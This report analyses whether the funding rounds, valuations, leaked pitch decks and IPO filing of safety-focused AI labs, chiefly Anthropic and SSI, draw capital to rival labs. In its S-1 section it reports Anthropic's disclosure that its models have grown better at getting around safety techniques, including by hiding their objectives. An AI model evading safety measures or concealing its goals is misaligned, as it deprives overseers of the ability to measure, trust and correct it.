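# Fundraising claims and valuations of safety-focused AI labs as signals that draw capital to the whole industry

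## Background: funding rounds, valuations and the claim about rivals

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Safety-focused labs are frontier labs that give reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for existing. The best known is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and in November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering in history. Another is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded in 2024.

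Critics argue that safety-focused AI labs, by raising money, may speed up a race they say they want to make safer. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to raise billions of dollars, which means persuading investors that frontier AI will be enormously valuable. Investors who come to believe this may also fund the lab's rivals.

### Why frontier labs need so much capital

The main expense is computing power, or compute. Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and answering customers' requests afterwards takes more. A lab has to pay for much of this, or commit to paying, before it knows what the model will earn.

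Anthropic's early rounds were already meant to pay for compute. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million, it said the money would go to "computationally-intensive research". A year later it raised another $580 million with a staff of around 40, or more than $14 million per employee. SSI's fundraising is tied even more closely to compute. The company has no product or revenue, and in July 2026 only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake that month, and that SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year.

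The sums are much larger at Anthropic's present size. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) described new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, plus access to SpaceX's data centers. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) It reported run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $47 billion. By the time it went public, its computing commitments had reached nearly $900 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and some of the promised capacity depended on financing that Anthropic does not control. The commitments span years, so they are not directly comparable with annual revenue, but the gap suggests why even a fast-growing lab keeps going back to investors.

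### Which labs count as safety-focused

This report defines a safety-focused lab by its stated purpose, whether or not the lab lives up to it. This is partly for convenience, since outsiders can check a stated purpose far more easily than conduct. The definition also suits the question, because the stated purpose is what investors see.

By this test, Anthropic and SSI qualify. Anthropic has called itself an AI safety and research company since its first funding round. It is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. SSI says its only goal is a safe superintelligence. OpenAI qualifies in its early years. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 on, and for that period this report treats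 OpenAI as a rival.

People dispute the "safety-focused" label for all three labs. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. A federal court dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury trial, and Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*. SSI keeps its research secret, so the evidence for its label is largely its own statements.

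Much of the argument about Anthropic concerns its governance and candour. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake and can generally choose the directors who will form a majority of the board. The founders, though, hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down both the danger and its own willingness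 to make real sacrifices for safety.

### How a private round sets a valuation

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a small group of investors. One or more lead investors negotiate a price per share with the company, based on its revenue, its growth and the valuations of similar companies, and the other investors generally pay the same price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones.

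Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 shows the arithmetic. (Companies label their successive private rounds with letters.) Investors put in $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Subtracting the new money gives what the existing shares were worth at the same price:

965 − 65 = $900 billion (the pre-money valuation)

The new investors' share of the company is their money divided by the post-money figure:

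65 ÷ 965 ≈ 0.067, or about 6.7%

The $965 billion valuation is based on the sale of about one fifteenth of the company for $65 billion. Investors in private rounds usually get preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares therefore tends to overstate what the company is worth. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from investments that the big cloud companies had already committed to make, so the round brought in about $50 billion in new pledges.

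A price set this way still affects more than the people who agreed to it, because existing investors use it to revalue their shares. Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, citing the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds, according to a passage from its quarterly filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

These valuations reflect revenue growth as well as investor mood. In September 2025 Anthropic's valuation was a little under 37 times its run-rate revenue. By May 2026 the valuation had risen more than fivefold, but revenue had grown faster, so the ratio had fallen to about 21.

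### How a public offering differs

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. It has to disclose far more than in a private round, and its share price then changes as investors trade.

Anthropic's offering took a little under six months from first filing to first trade. In June 2026 Anthropic confidentially sent the regulator a draft S-1. On October 26 it filed the public version (Anthropic, 2026), which did not yet include a price or a number of shares. It could not sell any shares until the registration took effect. In November it proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share, then sold shares at $83. Trading began on November 19.

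From then on, anyone with a brokerage account could help set Anthropic's valuation. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company on its first day of trading at $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50 and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of $97.17. Both figures imply about 18 billion shares, which makes the company worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a much lower total for nearly the same closing price, most likely because it counted fewer shares, perhaps leaving out some classes of stock. The $1.5 trillion figure fits better with Reuters' calculation that the founders' stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

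### The rounds from 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's investors changed as its funding rounds grew. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI, led the 2021 round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next. In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in which Google also invested. By March 2025 Anthropic was announcing its valuation in the headline (Anthropic, 2025). Six months later its backers included a Canadian teachers' pension plan and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and in February 2026 Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion round (GIC, 2026).

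This shift probably matters for the claim about rivals. Other investors learn little about what AI might earn when people with settled views on AI risk fund a lab, but they learn more when a pension fund pays a published price.

For comparison, OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, then the largest private round in history according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*, and $122 billion a year later. SSI's figures are the least certain. Neither SSI nor Nvidia disclosed the size of the July 2026 investment, and the $5 billion figure comes from an unnamed source quoted by Seetharaman (2026) in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. Anthropic's (2026) final totals for the listing include the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy.

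| Date | Lab | Round | Money raised | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Series A | $124 million | – | Anthropic |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Series B | $580 million | – | Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | Series C | $450 million | – | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | SSI | First round | $1 billion | $5 billion | 智东西 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
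| March 2025 | SSI | Second round (press reports) | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | 智东西; Dina |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Private round | $40 billion | – | The Stack |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Private round | $122 billion | $852 billion | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
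| May 2026 | Anthropic | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | SSI | Nvidia investment | $5 billion (one unnamed source) | – | Seetharaman |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Public offering, plus private sale to seven technology companies | $93.5 billion plus $26.0 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | Anthropic; valuation from ABC News' figures |

*A dash means that the source gives no valuation. About $1.9 billion of the $93.5 billion went to existing shareholders who sold in the offering.*

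Lettered rounds account for only part of the money raised. Anthropic also held a Series D, and between rounds it took large investments from its cloud suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion by late 2024 and Google added $1 billion in early 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). Anthropic's rounds in the table up to Series H total about $113 billion, while Mowshowitz, working from the S-1, puts the total raised before the listing at $141 billion. The gap is proportionally larger for SSI, whose two rounds total $3 billion, while the data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment.

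### The claim as a chain of four links

A signal is an observable act or statement from which investors infer something they cannot see directly. A funding round can be one, and so can a forecast in a pitch to investors. The critics' claim is that signals from safety-focused labs cause a capital spillover, meaning a change in the money available to rival labs that would not have happened without the signal. As a causal chain it runs:

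1. A safety-focused lab makes a claim about the value of frontier AI, or gets a price from investors.
2. Other investors change their expectations about frontier AI.
3. Rival labs raise more money, or raise it on better terms.
4. Rival labs develop AI faster.

"Better terms" mostly means a higher price per share. A rival that needs $10 billion has to sell 10% of the company at a post-money valuation of $100 billion, but only 5% at $200 billion. At the higher valuation, its owners can keep the other 5% or sell it too and raise $20 billion in total.

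Each link can fail independently. Investors may already believe the lab's claims, in which case its round won't change their minds. They may change their minds only about that lab and move money to it from its rivals, which would make the spillover negative. Rivals may raise more for unrelated reasons, such as a good product. The discussion here covers the first three links because they concern prices, investors and sums raised, all of which leave records.

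The fourth is plausible because compute is a main input to AI progress and money buys compute, which is also why labs raise so much. But buying it can take a long time. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic still had $131 billion of its $141 billion on hand when it filed. Cash in reserve helps a lab sign long contracts for computing capacity, but it has not yet paid for any training. Chips, memory and electricity are also in limited supply, and when several labs bid for them, some of the extra money goes into higher prices. A lab may spend what remains on serving its existing customers.

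Labs can also raise money well before they have a use for it. SSI had $1 billion by September 2024 but did not announce until July 2026 that its research had become "worth scaling".

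## What safety-focused labs have told investors

Since 2015, safety-focused labs have told funders what frontier AI will cost and what it may be worth. They published some of these claims and filed others with the US securities regulator. Journalists obtained much of the rest from leaks. A company that misstates an important fact in an S-1, the form it files to register shares for public sale, is liable to the people who buy those shares. A pitch deck, the slides a startup shows potential investors, gets far less scrutiny, and when one leaks, the public usually sees only a few lines chosen by a reporter.

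### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge (2015)

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion to their new nonprofit, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million until Elon Musk urged "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". The fuller text in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that he was comparing the figure with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

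By March 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total much closer to the original $100 million target than to the $1 billion announced in 2015. Musk may have been sincere in 2015. By OpenAI's account, he withheld money in late 2017 during a dispute over control of a planned for-profit company, and he left a few months later. OpenAI released its emails with Musk as it prepared to fight his lawsuit, so it had a motive to choose ones that reflected badly on him.

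Musk's email shows a founder choosing a headline funding figure for how it would look beside other companies' budgets, which outsiders rarely see. However, nobody could buy shares in the nonprofit, and the email was partly about winning over the public and recruits. Expected costs soon exceeded that figure. In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

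### Anthropic's early decks (2022 and 2023)

The earliest Anthropic deck to surface dates from 2022, according to *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked* (Dominguez, 2026), an article in a newsletter for startup founders. In its ten slides, Anthropic led with safety rather than with what its models could do, and it offered a waitlist of 2,500 companies in place of a product. The date is doubtful because Dominguez places the deck both in late 2022 and before the $580 million Series B, which Anthropic announced in April of that year. He also says the company had 100 employees, when it then had about 40. The slides may well be genuine but misdated.

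The 2023 deck is better documented and much more ambitious. TechCrunch obtained it that April, while Anthropic was raising its Series C. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* excerpts the main points. Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to challenge OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a model, tentatively called Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months.

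Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a reworded repost of the TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had been seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, which would have brought its total funding to $1.3 billion. The new model would have cost more than three quarters of that total.

Most of the cost was compute. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic expected training to take on the order of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips. That was roughly thirty times the number of operations OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which was about 3 × 10²³.

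Anthropic also gave investors a reason to hurry. It said that models like these could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

### What "too far ahead" meant

People who quote that sentence disagree about what Anthropic was predicting. Some think it meant the leader would pull ahead of everyone, including the other frontier labs. Anthropic wrote "anyone" and made no exceptions, and it presented the plan as a way to compete with OpenAI.

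Others read the forecast as predicting an oligopoly, in which several companies reach the frontier by 2026 and keep competing with each other, and only newcomers are shut out. Anthropic's use of the plural "companies" fits this reading better, as does its position in 2023. It had less money than OpenAI and no comparable product, so predicting a single winner would have been an odd way to attract investors to the company in second or third place.

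The oligopoly reading seems more likely to be what Anthropic meant, but it is not obviously more reassuring than the single-winner reading. An investor who expects Anthropic to be the only winner has no reason to fund anyone else. But if four or five companies will win and the chance to join them ends in 2026, investors have a reason to fund several contenders quickly, and a company outside the group has a reason to spend heavily to get in.

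Such a lead could last in at least two ways. A lab whose models do a large share of the economy's work could earn enough to outspend its competitors on the next model. Or its models could speed up its own research, so that each generation helps build the next one sooner. Anthropic returned to the second idea in its S-1.

### SSI's "straight shot" (2024)

SSI's founders made their pitch publicly in the lab's launch statement of June 2024. They described a "straight-shot" lab whose only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In practice, this meant the lab would sell nothing until it had built one. The founders said this focus would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

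An investor in SSI therefore has no sales to value and has to guess at the size of the prize and the chance of winning it. Suppose success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worth nothing. Ignoring the wait and any later share sales, the $5 billion valuation of September 2024 then implies a chance of success of 0.5%:

5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005

At the $32 billion reported in the spring of 2025, the implied chance is 3.2%. If the prize were $10 trillion, both percentages would be a tenth as large. So investors could pay these prices while thinking SSI would very probably fail, provided they thought superintelligence would be worth enough to whoever built it. Any other lab with a chance of building it could make the same case to investors.

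SSI has given outsiders almost nothing to check. It made no revenue forecast in its launch statement and set no release date for its one product.

### Leaked projections (2025 and 2026)

Anthropic's leaked 2025 forecasts look more like those of an ordinary, if very fast-growing, software company. In late 2025, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic projected revenue of $4.7 billion for that year and as much as $70 billion for 2028. The company expected more than 80% of sales to come from businesses, mostly ones that build Claude into their own software.

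Anthropic also forecast its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. In 2024 the margin was minus 94% on paying users, meaning that each dollar of revenue came with about $1.94 in direct costs. Anthropic expected a margin of 50% in 2025 and as much as 77% by 2028. With these forecasts, it could answer the common objection that frontier labs lose money on each extra customer.

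In January 2026, the investment firm Coatue made a bolder forecast in a presentation. It expected Anthropic to be worth nearly $2 trillion by 2030 and perhaps $2.4 trillion a year later, according to *Claude AI*, a report in Telugu Times, a small community newspaper. Because the forecast came from an investor, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic was claiming, but it does suggest how far enthusiasm had spread among the investors who set valuations.

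That August The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors in its IPO that its total addressable market, the annual revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion. Dina (2026) points out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had just claimed a market of $28.5 trillion. Uber estimated its market at $6 trillion in 2019 by counting every mile that people travel in private cars and on public transport.

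Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC defended the logic to Fortune (2026). He argued that if Claude can do a programmer's work from start to finish, its market is whatever employers pay for that work. But he doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of that market, because companies might turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. An investor who agreed with him about both the size of the market and Anthropic's share of it might well put money into one of those cheaper competitors.

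A draft of the prospectus leaked at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the draft showed a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge, and $518 billion of computing commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel. Anthropic (2026) gave none of these figures when it announced in June that it had submitted a draft. Investors learned them over several weeks, rather than on a single date, from leaks and an Anthropic investor day.

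### The S-1 (October 2026)

The public S-1 is the fullest statement of Anthropic's case and the only one that carries the legal liability of a registration statement. Garfinkle (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic calls AI one of the most consequential technologies in history and writes of an "age of miracles", with benefits from shorter queues at government offices to a possible cure for cancer.

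*Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing describes a $40 trillion market, a third more than the August reports gave. That is about 27 times what businesses outside China spend on enterprise software, which the analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), puts at almost $1.5 trillion a year. The gap makes sense only if Anthropic expects AI to take over work that employers now pay people to do.

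The customer figures are easier to check. Half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter spending on Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses. Optimists conclude that Anthropic has room to grow, but a rival can conclude the same about itself, since these customers have plenty left to spend with other companies.

**Using AI to improve AI.** Mowshowitz concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which in turn do better research. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models already produce a large and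 growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

This repeats the argument of the 2023 deck with a clearer mechanism. If research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the models doing it, a small lead can grow. Anthropic now presents this as a danger to itself as well as an opportunity, since OpenAI or Google might be the first to have models that develop their own successors. For an investor in one of those labs, the passage is a reason to put in more money, and it comes from a competitor that is legally liable for what it says.

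**Competition.** Most of what Anthropic discloses about its rivals gives reason to doubt that it has a secure lead. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year, while Anthropic's contracts for compute run for years and include minimum payments. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in Anthropic, supply it with compute and compete with it. Anthropic also spent over $3 billion on marketing in six months, which Garfinkle takes as a reminder that AI still has to be sold, in a market where models may become interchangeable.

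Garfinkle puts the computing bill at up to $567 billion, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz at $637 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Part of the difference probably comes from contracts that are easy to cancel. Anthropic, for example, may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that commitments on this scale will make a $2 trillion valuation very hard to justify, however fast revenue grows.

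Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing to go public, 94 list risks. Most of these risks are standard for such a filing, but some are not. Anthropic warns that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

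Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the filing, which he thinks deals with existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of getting AI to pursue the intended goals as routine engineering. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants its other proposals for pacing frontier development to apply to the whole industry.

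Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over something they were warned about. Investors therefore learn little about what Anthropic's managers believe from a general sentence about catastrophe. Anthropic's admission that its models are getting harder to measure is more informative, because it is specific and could hurt sales. Some investors may still take it mainly as a sign that the product is powerful.

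### How the forecasts turned out

The checkable forecasts about Anthropic have mostly come true, and the boldest came true years early.

| Forecast | When and how it became public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic raises up to $5 billion in two years | April 2023, leaked | Amazon alone had committed $8 billion by late 2024, with part of it still to be paid |
| Revenue of $4.7 billion in 2025 | Late 2025, leaked | $4.6 billion |
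| Revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028 | Late 2025, leaked | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $67 billion a year |
| Valuation of nearly $2 trillion by 2030 (Coatue) | January 2026, leaked | $2.01 trillion at the opening price on November 19, 2026, and about $1.75 trillion at that day's close |

The 2025 revenue forecast deserves little credit, since the year was nearly over. The 2028 forecast is more striking because it was far too low. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites annual revenue from the S-1 of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in about $33 billion. Compute and infrastructure costs also moved in the promised direction, falling from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

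In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic overall, but closer than almost anyone else. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

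An investor who believed Anthropic's decks would have done very well. That doesn't show that pitch decks are generally reliable, because people leak and reread the decks of companies that succeed. Many startups made large promises in 2023 and then shrank or sold themselves, and hardly anyone checks their decks now. Fast growth also doesn't show that Anthropic's valuation is right. Parekh notes that Anthropic expects growth to slow, possibly significantly. It did slow in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% after more than doubling the quarter before.

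Claude-Next is impossible to score. Anthropic never released a model under that name, and "ten times more capable" has no agreed unit.

### Whether latecomers caught up

The forecast that nobody could catch the leaders is harder to judge, partly because the period it covers has barely begun. Anthropic said the gap would become too wide to close in the cycles after the best models of 2025 and 2026. If the forecast is right, though, the gap should already be growing.

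There is little sign that any leading lab is too far ahead for the others to catch. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the lead shifts among them. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when the practical quality of its models slipped relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A lab too far ahead to catch would not lose ground like that within a few months. If Anthropic meant in 2023 that one lab would pull away from all the others, events so far count against that prediction.

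The oligopoly version has held up better. All three leaders were already frontier labs when Anthropic wrote the deck, and companies that arrived or restarted later are still behind. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Meta's relaunched Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of model ability, against 65 for Anthropic's best public model, though the score does not cover a stronger version that Meta also has. SSI, founded in 2024, has released nothing to test.

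Chinese labs have stayed closer than the deck implied. Their best openly downloadable models trail the frontier by some months, and on narrower tests the gap can disappear. The news agency AFP reported in July 2026 that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. An overall gap of months is hard to reconcile with a lead that nobody can close. However, the leading American labs have stronger models than the ones they release, so public comparisons may understate their lead.

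Followers can also learn from the leaders' products through distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and some outside experts believe much of it came from distillation, according to Fried. If they are right, some of Anthropic's revenue came from competitors who were using its models to catch up.

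## How investors learn from another lab's funding

People who invest in Anthropic's rivals can also read its forecasts and see its valuations in the news. The more easily a lab with poor prospects could have sent the same signals, the less these investors should learn from them. Spence (1973) worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* for employers, who have to hire people before knowing how productive they are.

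### Why a signal has to cost something

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the less productive workers find it harder, so each unit of education costs them 1 and costs the others 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Any worker can get 1 without studying. With 1.5 units of education, a less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. So only the more productive workers study, and employers are right to pay them more.

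A signal can separate good candidates from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to send. If education were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

Funding rounds fit this model, except that the investors bear the cost of the signal instead of the lab. A lab that raises $30 billion gains money, while its investors lose money if it disappoints, so a round is mainly a signal from them to other investors. The lab contributes by letting them look closely, which does little harm to a lab with good results and much more to one with something to hide.

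Spence was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But Anthropic has raised money from investors repeatedly, and a forecast that missed badly would have made the next round harder, so even its unverifiable claims carry some weight.

### From pitch deck to registration statement

Economists call a claim cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Claims in a pitch deck are close to cheap talk, because any lab can write that it will outpace its competitors, whatever its technology is like. Investors who hear the pitch can at least ask questions and demand evidence.

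When a lab's pitch deck leaks, more people see the same slides. The lab probably didn't write them with its rivals' investors in mind, but it did write them to impress someone. Its plans are often more useful to outsiders than its predictions. In 2023, for example, outsiders learned that Anthropic meant to spend $1 billion on a single model, and a rival could compare that figure with its own budget without accepting any forecast about the economy.

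A priced round is stronger evidence because investors in a large round have usually seen accounts and customer contracts that the public hasn't, and then staked money on what they saw. Outsiders can learn from that decision without seeing the documents themselves, but they should discount the headline price for the extra rights that preferred shares carry.

An S-1 is the hardest of these to fake, because the company is legally liable for false statements in it and an outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts. Auditors don't check forecasts, though, so Anthropic's S-1 is strong evidence about its past revenue but much weaker evidence that AI will one day have a $40 trillion market or bring an "age of miracles".

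### Nvidia's look at SSI's research

SSI is a useful test case because outsiders have little besides its funding to judge it by. When Nvidia (2026) announced its investment that July, it said it had entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company’s closely guarded research". Nvidia's engineers are better placed than most investors to judge research on training AI. After they looked at SSI's work, Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion, though it was free to decline.

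One reason to discount this is that Nvidia was also winning a customer. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, and that the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a supplier. SSI will presumably spend some of the money on Nvidia's products. If it spent $5 billion on systems that cost Nvidia half that to make, the net cost of Nvidia's stake would be $2.5 billion.

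Nvidia also already had a stake in SSI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and existing shareholders gain when a company looks promising. Nvidia backs SSI's competitors too. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). It has also announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, another frontier developer, which plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Because Nvidia funds many of its customers, other investors can learn less from its investment in SSI.

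News reports can also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia said SSI had reached significant research milestones, but Nvidia's press release doesn't mention any. It is reasonable to conclude that SSI had something worth showing, but not much more.

### How far one round should move an investor

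Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier AI will pay off. A lab then raises a huge round. The investor thinks such a round had an 80% chance of happening if frontier AI will pay off and a 40% chance if it won't. The new belief is:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 46%

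Now suppose investors are so enthusiastic about AI that the round had a 70% chance of happening even if frontier AI won't pay off:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 33%

The round is the same size in both cases, but in the first it was twice as likely to happen if AI pays off as if it doesn't, and in the second only about 1.14 times as likely.

Suppose a rival's shares will be worth $500 billion if frontier AI pays off and nothing if it doesn't. Without a discount for risk or the wait, the investor would have valued the rival at $150 billion before the round.

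| | Round is good evidence | Round mostly reflects enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the round if AI pays off | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of the round if it doesn't | 40% | 70% |
| Belief after the round | 46% | 33% |
| Value of the rival after the round | $231 billion | $164 billion |
| Belief if the lab tries to raise and fails | 12.5% | 22% |

As the last row shows, if a successful round is good news, a failed one must be bad news. For an investor who reasons correctly, the two balance out in advance. In the first case, the round succeeds 52% of the time and fails 48%, and the weighted average of the two resulting beliefs is 30%, which is where the investor started.

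So labs can't keep raising the hopes of careful investors just by holding funding rounds. If Anthropic's rounds made investors keener on its rivals, either the rounds contained real good news about AI or investors read too much into them. Investors would have read too much into them if they overlooked the general enthusiasm and moved to 46% when the evidence only justified 33%. The lab deserves less blame if the good news was real, because investors would probably have learned it a little later anyway, from products and revenue, and the round would mostly have brought rivals money sooner.

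The people who fund a second huge round have usually seen the first, so the second round is not fully independent evidence. If it were, and if it were equally strong, it would raise the investor's estimate from 46% to 63%.

### Industry news and lab-specific news

The example assumes that investors learn from a funding round only whether frontier AI will pay off. In practice, they also learn about which lab will do well. News about the industry is relevant to valuing every frontier lab, but good news about the lab raising money is a reason to value that lab more highly and its competitors less.

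Suppose investors expect frontier labs to be worth $1 trillion in total and expect one of Anthropic's rivals to have 30% of that, or $300 billion. Anthropic then announces a funding round that persuades investors the total will be $1.2 trillion.

- If the rival's expected share stays at 30%, it is now worth $360 billion.
- If the round also makes Anthropic look stronger, and the rival's expected share falls to 25%, it is still worth $300 billion.
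- If the share falls to 20%, it is worth $240 billion, and the round has hurt it.

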